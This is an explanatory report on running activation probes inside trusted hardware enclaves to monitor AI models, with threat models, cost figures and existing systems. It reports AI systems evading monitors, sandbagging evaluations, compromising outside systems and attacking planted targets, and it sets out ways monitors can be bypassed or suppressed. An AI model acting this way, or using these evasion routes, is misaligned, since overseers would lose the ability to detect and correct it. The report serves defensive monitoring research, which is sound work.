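# Running activation probes inside trusted hardware to monitor AI systems

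## What a hardware-protected activation monitor is and why it is proposed

A hardware-protected activation monitor is a proposed safeguard for large AI models that runs an activation probe inside a trusted execution environment. An activation probe, a technique from interpretability research, is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while the model runs and scores them for a property such as deception or sabotage. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a computer security technique that uses hardware to isolate an area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, as long as the isolation holds. With the probe inside the enclave, an outsider could in principle check that an approved monitor was running without trusting the company that owns the machine. Engineers have built both parts, but nobody appears to have published a system that combines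 them.

### One request, followed through the system

Suppose a software company asks an AI agent to repair a failing test in its code. The serving software splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the model's layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation, h, for each token. The activation is a vector, often several thousand numbers long. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, but they contain much of the information the model has computed about the text so far. Some of that information lies along fixed directions, which a probe can pick out with simple arithmetic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes to find out what a trained model represents and at which layer, and only later used them as safety monitors.

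The simplest probe is linear. It holds one weight for every number in the activation, plus a constant, and computes a score:

s = w·h + b

For example, an activation might have only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe might have weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and a constant b = −0.5. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, which sum to 1.1, and adding the constant gives a score of 0.6. The sigmoid function converts this score to about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes the usual way to train a probe, which is to run the model on texts labelled 0 or 1 for the property, then choose w and b to minimise a penalty that grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The monitored model does not change, and it does no extra work because it computes its activations anyway. This is why *GateWatch* (2026) says probes could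 need much less computation than a second language model that reads the text.

One agent task can produce thousands of tokens and so thousands of scores, which the system has to combine. It can average them or take the highest. With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring gives exactly the same result as averaging the scores. Taking the highest score gives a different result, because one suspicious token can determine the combined score. If the combined score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The alarm policy specifies the unit scored, how scores are combined and the threshold. An approver would have to sign the probe's weights, layer, scoring rule, threshold and code together as one detector package, because a change to any of them changes what sets off the alarm.

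Three numbers measure how well such a detector works. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger one. It means little without its unit, because one false alarm per thousand tokens produces far more alarms than one per thousand tasks. AUROC, the measure research papers report most often, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so an operator can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect.

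Finally, the enclave signs the result. The signed record goes to an outside verifier, such as an auditor, regulator or customer, or into a transparency log, an append-only record in which later changes are detectable.

### What the enclave adds

Phones already use enclaves to handle fingerprints and guard cryptographic keys. Server enclaves work on the same principle, which *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short value that changes if even one bit of the software changes, and the hardware's record of these hashes is called the measurement.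 The chip then signs a report containing the measurement, which is called the attestation. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the report is fresh, and that the measurement matches the expected software.

A hash alone shows that some fixed program is running but not which one, so it must be compared with the hash of a known program. Trask and colleagues therefore build their software from public source code in a way that gives anyone who repeats the build an identical file and hash. Even then, the attestation only identifies the program, so an approved probe would pass even if it were a poor detector.

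The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold: the chip, its firmware, the operating system inside the enclave and the monitoring program. The verifier has to trust some of it without being able to check it. Trask and colleagues note that nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest firmware from source, so the guarantee assumes that the manufacturer and the machine's owner will not collude.

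Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), but for a long time enclaves covered only the central processor. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends this protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the central processor and the GPU each supply an attestation, traffic between them is encrypted, and prompts, weights and activations are all protected. Protecting the activations matters because a probe's output can be trusted only if the activations it receives can be.

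A monitor also has two requirements that an enclave does not meet by default. The first is binding, which is evidence that the activations the probe read are the ones that produced a given output, and did not come from a harmless request run alongside. The second is coverage, which is the share of the operator's AI computation that passes through the monitor. (The operator is whoever runs the hardware and the serving software, often the developer itself.) In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, the party that hosts the enclave keeps one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. Hardware of this kind cannot keep a monitor running against the hardware owner's wishes, but it can make a shutdown noticeable if someone is expecting a signed record.

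### The first reason: text can mislead a monitor

Most monitoring of AI agents relies on text. A person or another model reads the agent's answers, its tool calls and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This method depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of the computation behind it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought had become less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled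 for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so they show more about its ability to hide than its inclination to. OpenAI's other evaluations were more reassuring about inclination, with Astra breaking security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also saw no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, but still concluded that auditing has to develop beyond the chain of thought. Astra uses a looped design, which passes the same token through some of its layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Outside experts were more worried about where this trend leads, and several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models reasoned in ways no human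 could read.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the Deception Team at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI (2026), makes the fullest argument for looking inside the model instead. White-box tools have access to a model's internals, while a black-box monitor sees only inputs and outputs. The team's first objection to black-box monitoring is that a monitor strong enough to follow a capable model may itself be untrustworthy, while a weaker one may be easy to fool. The team built a model to demonstrate each problem. The first gave accurate safety verdicts on nearly everything, but passed certain dangerous transcripts of its own as safe. The second wrote bogus solutions to programming problems and attached a justification, and a small monitor accepted them despite an explicit warning to look out for that trick. A third model was trained to use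 the word "incidentally" in answers about physics, and convincingly denied the habit when questioned. In a case like that, the outputs may contain no evidence for a monitor to find.

FAR.AI built these models to fail, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The case for probes is more speculative. FAR.AI reasons that to deceive strategically, a model must keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it, and that a probe could find that representation. A linear probe also has no goals, so a model cannot collude with it. FAR.AI expects models to have trouble hiding from probes during ordinary training, because the relevant representations are useful and suppressing them tends to damage the model's abilities.

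It also acknowledges that a linear probe can extract only what the model represents linearly, may pick up the wrong feature, and starts without the broad knowledge that helps a language model cope with unfamiliar cases. The team thinks it would still be risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a finite record of inputs and outputs cannot settle whether a model is aligned and that internal states might narrow the uncertainty, but it does not claim that present tools are good enough.

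### Whether activations add anything to the transcript

Sceptics ask whether a probe catches anything that a competent reader of the transcript would miss. Their objection is stronger than it first seems, because anyone with the model's weights and the tokens it has processed could recompute its activations. A text monitor doesn't have access to the model's own computation, and the dispute is over how much that access would improve monitoring in practice.

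Published comparisons do not settle whether probes can detect anything that the text doesn't reveal. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025), a probe roughly matched language-model classifiers of intermediate size while being about a million times more efficient. This is a strong argument for using probes as a first filter that needs little compute, but it doesn't show that they detect more than a text classifier could. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that asking the model about a text was a reasonable baseline, which probes beat once they had enough training data.

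*A False Average* (2026) probed the activations of models serving as monitors while they judged whether another system's work was legitimate or a disguised cheat. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94 for a model of 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one of 32 billion, while the same models' stated verdicts scored 0.57 and 0.69. When the offending action was obvious, the verdicts tracked it, and in ambiguous cases a behavioural check could not explain why the probe did better. The paper therefore cautions against concluding that the monitors withheld what they had detected. Because the monitors were given only the other system's transcript, whatever the probe picked up must have been in the text already, and the verdicts failed to reflect it.

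Low cost is therefore a better-supported argument for probes than their possible ability to detect knowledge that a model doesn't reveal in its text, though the second argument is more interesting. A model that can write misleading text may also be able to alter its activations to mislead a probe. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far models can shift their own activations on request, and finds that open-weight models differ in this ability.

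### The second reason: whoever controls the machine controls the monitor

Even an excellent probe can be tampered with, because it is a program running on somebody's computer. On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual ones, can read and change the memory of the programs above them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this privileged access as the reason enclaves exist. Anyone with this access could replace the probe's weights, raise the threshold or discard the alarms. The operator is the obvious concern, because it loses out whenever the monitor interrupts its work. Even an honest operator may have no way to prove to a regulator that it is running the monitor faithfully, short of giving the regulator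 access to its systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) briefly describes the incident. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and widened its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring had not previously covered every run that used tools.

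Neither post reports that the agents interfered with a monitor. The incident shows that agents can gain access to machines nobody meant them to have, and the monitoring weakness OpenAI admits to is incomplete coverage, which an enclave alone does not fix. In a later, more relevant test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off and under instructions to develop exploits, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A monitor that shares a machine with a model like Sol under those conditions needs better protection than file permissions.

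An enclave keeps out both the operator and an intruding agent, because neither administrator rights nor a compromised operating system gives access to its memory. According to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, the hardware also disables debugging features inside the enclave that would let an outsider trace or alter the program as it runs. Gloria Z also sees a privacy benefit, because the operator may not need to read users' conversations to police misuse if users can verify that a safety filter runs inside the enclave and what it passes on.

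### What exists so far

Probes are in commercial use. OpenAI's monitoring system begins with activation classifiers that run at every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that the whole system, including the investigators, adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes activation classifiers for sensitive domains that can intervene while the model is working. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) builds linear probes into a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's two posts on its safeguards don't mention an enclave or any attestation that an outsider could check.

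Attested monitors also exist, but they read text. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses an enclave to prove that a guardrail ran. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* runs a language-model classifier in an enclave, and both the monitor and the monitored party must sign a plan stating what the classifier may look for. Other projects have used enclaves for testing before deployment. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety benchmarks in enclaves and publishes signed results, and Trask and colleagues evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, inside an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

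Some papers focus on the monitoring hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines a "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that would have access to all traffic to and from the chip and some of its internal state. The processor exists only as a design. *TERMon* (2026) proposes a small hardware circuit for AI on local devices. The circuit checks eight numbers, some drawn from activations, against the ranges seen in normal operation. It detects abnormal operation, which is not the same as recognising deception.

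The closest existing work is from Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells AI services running in enclaves. It ran a research tool that copies out a model's activations, layer by layer, under NVIDIA's confidential computing. Activations can therefore already be read inside the protected boundary, though with a slowdown that Tinfoil attributes mostly to the tool. The tool copies activations out for researchers but does not score them against an approved threshold or sign the result. No system published by early October 2026 appears to do both and also bind the score to the answer the user received.

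## Deciding which adversaries the monitor must withstand

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what access they have, and what the system must still guarantee. Commercial enclaves come with a threat model written for companies that rent a server and don't want the cloud provider to read their data. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a non-profit that does security research for the US government, describes the usual arrangement. The cloud provider controls physical access to the machine, while the design treats the host's operating system and hypervisor as hostile. This arrangement is a poor fit for an AI company that runs its own models, because the company may own the building, administer the servers, write the serving software and train the model. It also loses the most from an alarm.

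Six adversaries matter for an activation monitor, ranging from a model that can only write text to a state that can open the machine. The easiest way to see what the enclave adds against each is to compare a probe inside it with the same probe running as an ordinary program on the same server. Both use the same weights, layer and threshold, so given the same activations they miss the same harmful cases and raise the same false alarms. The enclave helps only against an adversary who would otherwise tamper with the probe's calculation, settings or record.

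### Adversaries who can only supply text

A model might write misleading text but have no access to the machine it runs on. For example, it might report that it repaired a failing test when it had deleted the test. An ordinary software probe already avoids relying on the false report, because it scores the model's activations rather than its text. Moving the probe into an enclave doesn't make it better at detecting this deception. Detection depends on the probe itself, and is harder if the model can also conceal what its activations reveal.

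An outside user who misuses the model is in much the same position. The user can type a harmful request, or plant instructions in a web page that an agent will later read, an attack known as prompt injection. *AASE* (2026) proposes activation probes for both problems, and a third probe for compliance with a company's own policies. None of these probes needs an enclave, because the user has no account on the server and can't edit them.

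The enclave matters more to honest users, who may worry about what else the monitor looks for. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both parties sign each plan and must sign again to change its scope. A probe could run under the same rule.

### An agent with access to its host

An agent that repairs code or manages servers needs permission to run commands, and that permission may also give it access to the monitor. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes such an agent as an insider threat. Ordinary access control assumes that an accountable person starts every process, so it authorises only that person. That isn't enough if the agent's aims differ from those of the honest person who launched it. The paper's adversary can run code, interact with the operating system and modify its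 own kernels (the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU), but it can't alter the chip.

Against this agent, a software probe is safe only if everything beneath it is safe. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency, includes the hardware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the guest's own software in the trusted computing base of a shared cloud system. A vulnerability in any privileged component affects the whole system. An enclave keeps out even an agent with administrator rights, so on its own it protects more against this adversary than against any other.

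The hardware boundary has to separate the agent from the probe, though, and it doesn't if the agent's code runs in the probe's enclave. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for machine-learning programs in general. Its monitor shares a protected virtual machine with the workload it watches, but only the monitor's code can write to the execution record. The monitor also checks the workload's memory writes and indirect calls against what it has authorised. A probe that shared an enclave with the serving software would need similar isolation within the enclave.

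The alarm also needs protection after it leaves the probe, because an enclave achieves little if the agent can edit the log where its alarms are stored. Ma and Forzani leave detection to other researchers, but they require the signal that triggers their hardware throttle to stay within the same trusted area as the throttle.

A second computer could do some of the same work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a server that checks a model's outputs. The paper suggests that this server might be trusted because it uses an enclave, because its code is simple enough for people to watch closely, or because independent teams run several such servers in isolated environments. An attacker would then have to compromise the checking server as well as the one that runs the model. A probe on the second server would have to recompute the activations from the tokens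 and the model's weights, since a compromised first server could send false activations.

### Careless operators and determined ones

A negligent operator might leave an old probe in place after updating the model, or skip monitoring on internal runs to save computing time, without meaning to deceive anyone. With ordinary software, outsiders would not know, and the operator might not either. An attestation exposes a missing or outdated monitor, provided someone checks the attestation and its measurement covers everything relevant.

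The second condition is easy to get wrong. Gloria Z notes that Trail of Bits, a security firm, heavily emphasized incomplete measurement in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design. Feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments can all change what a program does, so if the measurement omits them, a program can pass the check and still behave differently from the approved one. Storing an alarm threshold in an unmeasured settings file would be this kind of mistake.

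A determined operator can do far more. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes a provider that controls the host operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware settings. The provider can start, stop, copy or replay virtual machines, and can delay or drop network messages. If the probe were ordinary software, such an operator could skip running it and give a regulator a fake log that showed no problems.

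An enclave prevents secret edits to the detector package, and its signature ties the scores to the approved program. *KNOX* (2026), a design for a regulatory sandbox, goes somewhat further by signing each policy together with hashes of the inputs that produced it, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later. It also attests every model call, decision and stop. A detector package could be protected the same way. The operator could still turn the machine off, use a different one, or change the model.

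### States and hardware vendors

Most enclave designs do not try to protect against an attacker who can open the machine. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which attests properties of large models, assumes a hostile host but trusts the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU, and leaves physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes a report from researchers that an attacker with administrator rights and access to the motherboard might compromise AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD planned no mitigation because its threat model excludes such attacks. An AI company that owns its data centre also has this kind of access, even if it lacks a state's resources.

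Signing keys are a separate danger. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid attestations for any software without possessing the chip. A vendor pressured by its government could therefore attest to a monitor that didn't exist. Outsiders also can't easily check the vendor's work. NVIDIA's GPU protection is proprietary and so complex that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct a coherent view of it before studying its security.

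Some proposals try to distribute this trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a chosen verifier might take over the vendor's authority to approve programs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses no mutually trusted chips. It relies on guards, access controls and inspection, and keeps the fast hardware separate from a few minimal devices on which security depends. Even a sound system may fail politically. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a high enough perceived chance of subversion could undermine verification between states.

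The enclave's contribution is therefore uneven across the six adversaries:

| Adversary | The probe as ordinary software | What the enclave adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that misleads in its text | Scores activations, so innocent wording alone doesn't clear the model | Nothing for detection, but outsiders can confirm that the probe ran | Whether the probe recognises deception, especially if the model conceals it |
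| Model with broad access to its host | Fails once the model gains administrator rights | Protects the probe's code, settings and scores | Shutdown, alarms in editable logs, agent code inside the same enclave |
| Outside user who misuses the model | Works as well as the detector allows | Nothing for detection, but honest users can check the monitor's scope | Harmful requests and injected instructions that the probe misses |
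| Negligent or cost-cutting operator | Works if the operator installs and maintains it | Exposes a missing or outdated monitor to anyone who checks | Settings outside the measurement, servers without a monitor |
| Operator set on suppressing alarms | Gives outsiders no reliable evidence | Prevents secret edits to the detector package and signed scores | Shutdown, unmonitored servers, withheld records, changed model weights |
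| State or hardware vendor with physical access or signing keys | Gives no protection | Makes physical tampering harder, but doesn't stop someone with the keys | Forged attestations, altered hardware, hidden data centres |

### Whether the operator can suppress an alarm

Whoever hosts one of today's enclaves can turn it off, so it would be literally false to promise that the operator can't suppress this kind of monitor. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, says AMD's design leaves the cloud provider "trusted for availability of the guest", meaning the protected virtual machine. Bertani, in *Confidential Computing*, lists denial of service against the guest as out of scope for AMD's design and for its counterparts from Intel, Arm and IBM. The technical notes *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* also list a host's refusal to schedule the GPU as out of scope. Advocates could make a separate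 promise that the model can't shape the monitor through its outputs.

A weaker but more realistic promise is that the operator can't suppress the monitor unnoticed while continuing to use the model. This first requires attestation, because without it nobody can tell the approved monitor from an imitation. The system could also encrypt the model's weights and release the decryption key only to an enclave with the right measurement, so that turning off the monitor would also stop the model. This works when a cloud company hosts somebody else's model. A developer that trained the model itself presumably has another copy of the weights, so withholding the key from its server would do much less to prevent it from running the model unmonitored.

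Ensuring that a monitor covers every AI workload is harder than attesting that the monitor is running. Gloria Z describes an operator whose hypervisor starts a second protected virtual machine that bypasses all monitoring. Because these machines are isolated from one another, the monitored one cannot detect the second, and its own attestation remains valid.

Gloria Z also estimates how much computation a small gap in monitoring could hide. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and one per cent of that capacity is hidden. The hidden share would perform 10^17 operations per second and take about 116 days (she rounds it to 100) to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a frontier model that needed 10,000 or more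 GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few, so the 100 hidden GPUs would be plenty for unmonitored agents.

Recording a cluster's network traffic could help reveal unmonitored work on known machines, but it doesn't find machines the operator never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

The last requirement is a delivery path that the operator doesn't control, because the operator could otherwise drop a signed alarm before it reaches the regulator. *Attestable Audits* offers one way around this, in which the user receives the signed record with the model's answer and can pass it to the regulator. That would work for customers but not for a company's internal agents, where the operator is also the user. Those agents' runs may be the ones a regulator most wants to see.

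For internal runs, the enclave could send signed records on a fixed schedule, so that a missing record would be grounds for suspicion. In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, Nagaraj (2026) similarly treats an unusually long gap in the log of a model's changes as a reason to suspect concealment. But a regulator can't tell from a gap alone whether an alarm was withheld or a network cable broke, so the parties would have to agree in advance how long a gap may last and what happens if it lasts longer.

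### Whether the model can shape the score

A model cannot persuade an activation probe through the text it writes. However, the model takes in each token it writes before producing the next, so its earlier text affects the later activations that the probe reads.

A larger problem is that the model's own weights produce the activations. In the linear probe s = w·h + b, the enclave can guarantee that w and b are the approved values and the arithmetic is correct, but not that the activations h still mean what they meant when researchers trained the probe.

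The three-number example from earlier shows the difference. The probe had weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and a constant of −0.5, and it gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.6. If the developer trains the model further, the same deceptive request might produce the activation (0.5, −1, 0.5) instead. The score is then 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.6, which is below a threshold of zero, so the alarm no longer sounds, even though nobody has changed the probe and every signature is valid. The model may still be just as deceptive, but it now represents the deception in a way this probe doesn't detect.

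Such a change could be a side effect of an update, or an operator could cause it deliberately. The measurement should therefore cover the monitored model's weights as well as the probe's. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that checking weights once isn't enough, because an attacker with memory access could alter them afterward. It proposes running the check on the GPU, where it is fast enough to repeat often.

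A new hash shows that the weights have changed, but not whether the change matters. Nagaraj studies models whose weights keep changing because they learn while in use, and proposes tracking how far their outputs move on a fixed set of test inputs. He also proves that, at any finite level of precision, this kind of monitoring misses some changes to the weights. He concludes that remote records can reduce the need for direct inspection but never replace it. The proof doesn't establish how large the undetected changes can be, so its practical importance is hard to judge. Tracking outputs may also be inadequate for an activation monitor, because a model's activations might shift enough to make the probe unreliable while its outputs hardly move. The safest rule is to test the detector with each new version of the model before approving the two together.

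### What survives as trust is removed

The guarantee also depends on which parts of the machine a verifier can trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) sets out four combinations of trusted and untrusted hosts and GPUs. The paper examines how an outsider can estimate how hard a GPU is working, given that even an H100 has no sealed log of its use and a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The same four combinations show how an activation monitor's guarantee shrinks as the verifier can trust less of the machine.

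NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode protects both the host and the GPU. The activations and the probe are both inside the boundary, so an outsider can trust the calculation as far as they trust the vendor. Monfared and colleagues caution that this mode doesn't guarantee control of the firmware or a full account of how the chip's resources are used, so the coverage problem remains. The protection also depends on configuration. In the setup that *PAL*M* describes, the enclave's protection covers the GPU only when the hypervisor assigns the GPU directly to that enclave.

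**Trusted host and untrusted GPU.** The whole host is secure, perhaps because it is tamper-resistant or can start only approved software. It can run the probe faithfully, keep it running and send its alarms. But the GPU might supply false activations, so the host may correctly score a computation that never took place.

If the enclave runs on the host and the GPU is untrusted, the GPU can still send the probe false activations. The verifier can now trust only the enclave, while the operator controls the rest of the host. The enclave can still issue random challenges and log the responses. It could also recompute a sample of the model's work on the CPU and compare the outputs, which would be slow but might catch a GPU that often returns false results.

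**Untrusted host and untrusted GPU.** Attestation fails in this case, so the probe no longer guarantees anything. A verifier can still send the GPU puzzles and time its answers, as Monfared and colleagues do, because a chip busy with other work responds more slowly. The timing can suggest that a GPU is in use, but it can't show whether the model running on it is deceptive.

A monitor that runs its probe on the central processor, alongside an ordinary GPU, would produce genuine signatures on unverified inputs. A verifier who checked only the signature could easily mistake this for the full guarantee.

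### Two laboratories

Suppose an honest laboratory gives an agent broad access to its servers, and the agent starts to interfere with its own monitoring. To detect this, the laboratory can require monitoring on every run, keep an inventory of its machines and send alarms to staff whose accounts the agent can't reach. Signing keys and physical attacks are minor worries, because the laboratory isn't trying to deceive anyone and the agent can't physically handle the hardware. An enclave would protect the probe well, and so might a separate server run by another team. Once the probe is isolated, the main remaining risk is that it is a poor detector, so further effort should probably go into testing it.

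Suppose a laboratory has agreed to pause any model whose alarms exceed a set rate, and the alarms begin two weeks before a major release. Nagaraj describes the same incentive for model updates, where a firm that must halt a model whenever it reports a significant change has a reason not to report one. The laboratory can avoid the pause without breaking the enclave. It can leave the approved monitor running on the public service and move the agents that set off the alarms to other machines. It can retrain the model until the alarms stop and describe the result as a safety improvement, which may be true. It can also hold back the signed records until after the release and blame a technical fault.

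All three leave the attestation valid. To catch them, an outside party needs an inventory of the laboratory's computers, a deadline for each record and the right to retest the detector whenever the model changes. A contract or a law has to provide these. The enclave makes them more useful, because the outside party can check that the approved monitor produced each record it receives.

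## Choosing where the probe runs

An activation has to get from the layer that computes it to the probe that scores it, and anyone who controls part of that route can swap it for a harmless one. A short route inside a single chip leaves little to attack, but a probe wired into the chip would need new hardware. A longer route works on machines that companies already own. The probe could run in any of four places: on the same confidential GPU as the model, in a separate enclave, on a guard chip sealed in beside the accelerator, or in the accelerator's own circuits. (An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU.)

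### How much data the probe has to read

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and activations 8,192 numbers long. At 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes, so one layer's activation for one token takes 16,384 bytes. If the server processes 10,000 tokens a second, copying out one layer's activations means moving

16,384 × 10,000 ≈ 164 million bytes (164 MB) a second.

Copying the activations from all 80 layers moves about 13 GB a second. Storing the copies for later checks would take about 14 TB a day for one layer and more than 1,100 TB a day for all 80.

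Running the probe takes little computation by comparison. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation, or about 16,000 operations per token. The model does roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. The probe therefore adds about one operation for every 8.5 million of the model's. Even 80 probes, one per layer, would add about one for every 100,000.

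The choice between the designs depends on how much data has to be sent, and hardly at all on processing power. A score is a single number of perhaps four bytes, so a probe that runs next to the activations sends on 40 KB a second instead of 164 MB. That is a good reason to run it there.

### Model and probe on the same confidential GPUs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for running a model inside an enclave, and a probe would fit into it with few changes. A program on the host starts the enclave and passes encrypted messages in and out. The enclave sends its attestation to a key server, which releases the key that decrypts the model's weights. The user's request stays encrypted until it is inside the enclave.

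The CPU part of the enclave then passes the request to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU computes the model's layers, and at the chosen layer the serving software gives the activation to the probe, which runs as a small extra calculation on the same GPU. The activation stays in the GPUs' protected memory, and only the score goes back to the CPU, which applies the alarm policy and signs the result.

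This requires a GPU with its own encryption, isolation and attestation, such as NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe attaching an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the CPU, an approach they call "not airtight". Data then travels between the enclave and the accelerator unencrypted.

The probe has to be part of the serving software, because NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the profiling tools that engineers normally use to watch a GPU's calculations. This helps with binding because the program that computes the answer also supplies the activation, though a verifier still needs evidence that it supplies the right one. But the verifier has to trust the whole serving program, which is far larger than the probe, and approve it again whenever the operator updates it. As with any enclave, the operator can still run the model elsewhere without the probe.

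### What confidential GPUs cost in speed

Few operators would accept protection that halved a model's speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured the slowdown from confidential computing on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Its two authors, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran each workload with and without confidential computing on the same GPUs, disks and model files. They did not audit the security.

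| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% as the number of users varied; median 1.2% and worst 6.5% as text lengths varied |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B on one GPU | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters on eight GPUs | About 10–13% |

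The 34–39% loss comes from software. After each step, the GPU copies the new token back to the CPU. Normally it starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait until the copy finishes. Moving the copying to a background worker almost eliminated the loss. Widely used serving software doesn't yet include this change as standard.

A probe's score has to make the same trip. Waiting for the score after every token could bring the delay back, although the benchmark didn't test this. Starting a separate calculation on the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so starting eighty probes one by one would add about a millisecond to a step that might take 5 to 20 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this added startup time by recording all of a step's calculations in advance and replaying them with one command, but the recording would have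 to include the probes.

With several GPUs, most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between them, which is heaviest while the model reads the prompt. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. On eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% of its speed when it wrote 256 tokens per answer and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. An agent that reads long files and replies with short commands might therefore slow down by more than the headline figures.

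### Support for larger models, and who sells it

The Blackwell results show that confidential computing can now span several GPUs within a single server, because the links between all eight GPUs were encrypted. Older accounts describe it as limited to one GPU. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* noted that existing versions did not support work spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

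Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory in total. At 16-bit precision, that could hold about 700 billion parameters, with almost no room left for the model's working memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have a few trillion parameters, so some of these models would need lower precision or more than one server.

Running a model across several servers is still difficult. Network cards can normally read a GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPUs of both machines. The Blackwell benchmark did not measure how much this slows a model. A new standard called TDISP would let network cards join the protected area, but the hardware and drivers for it weren't yet available on the benchmark's system.

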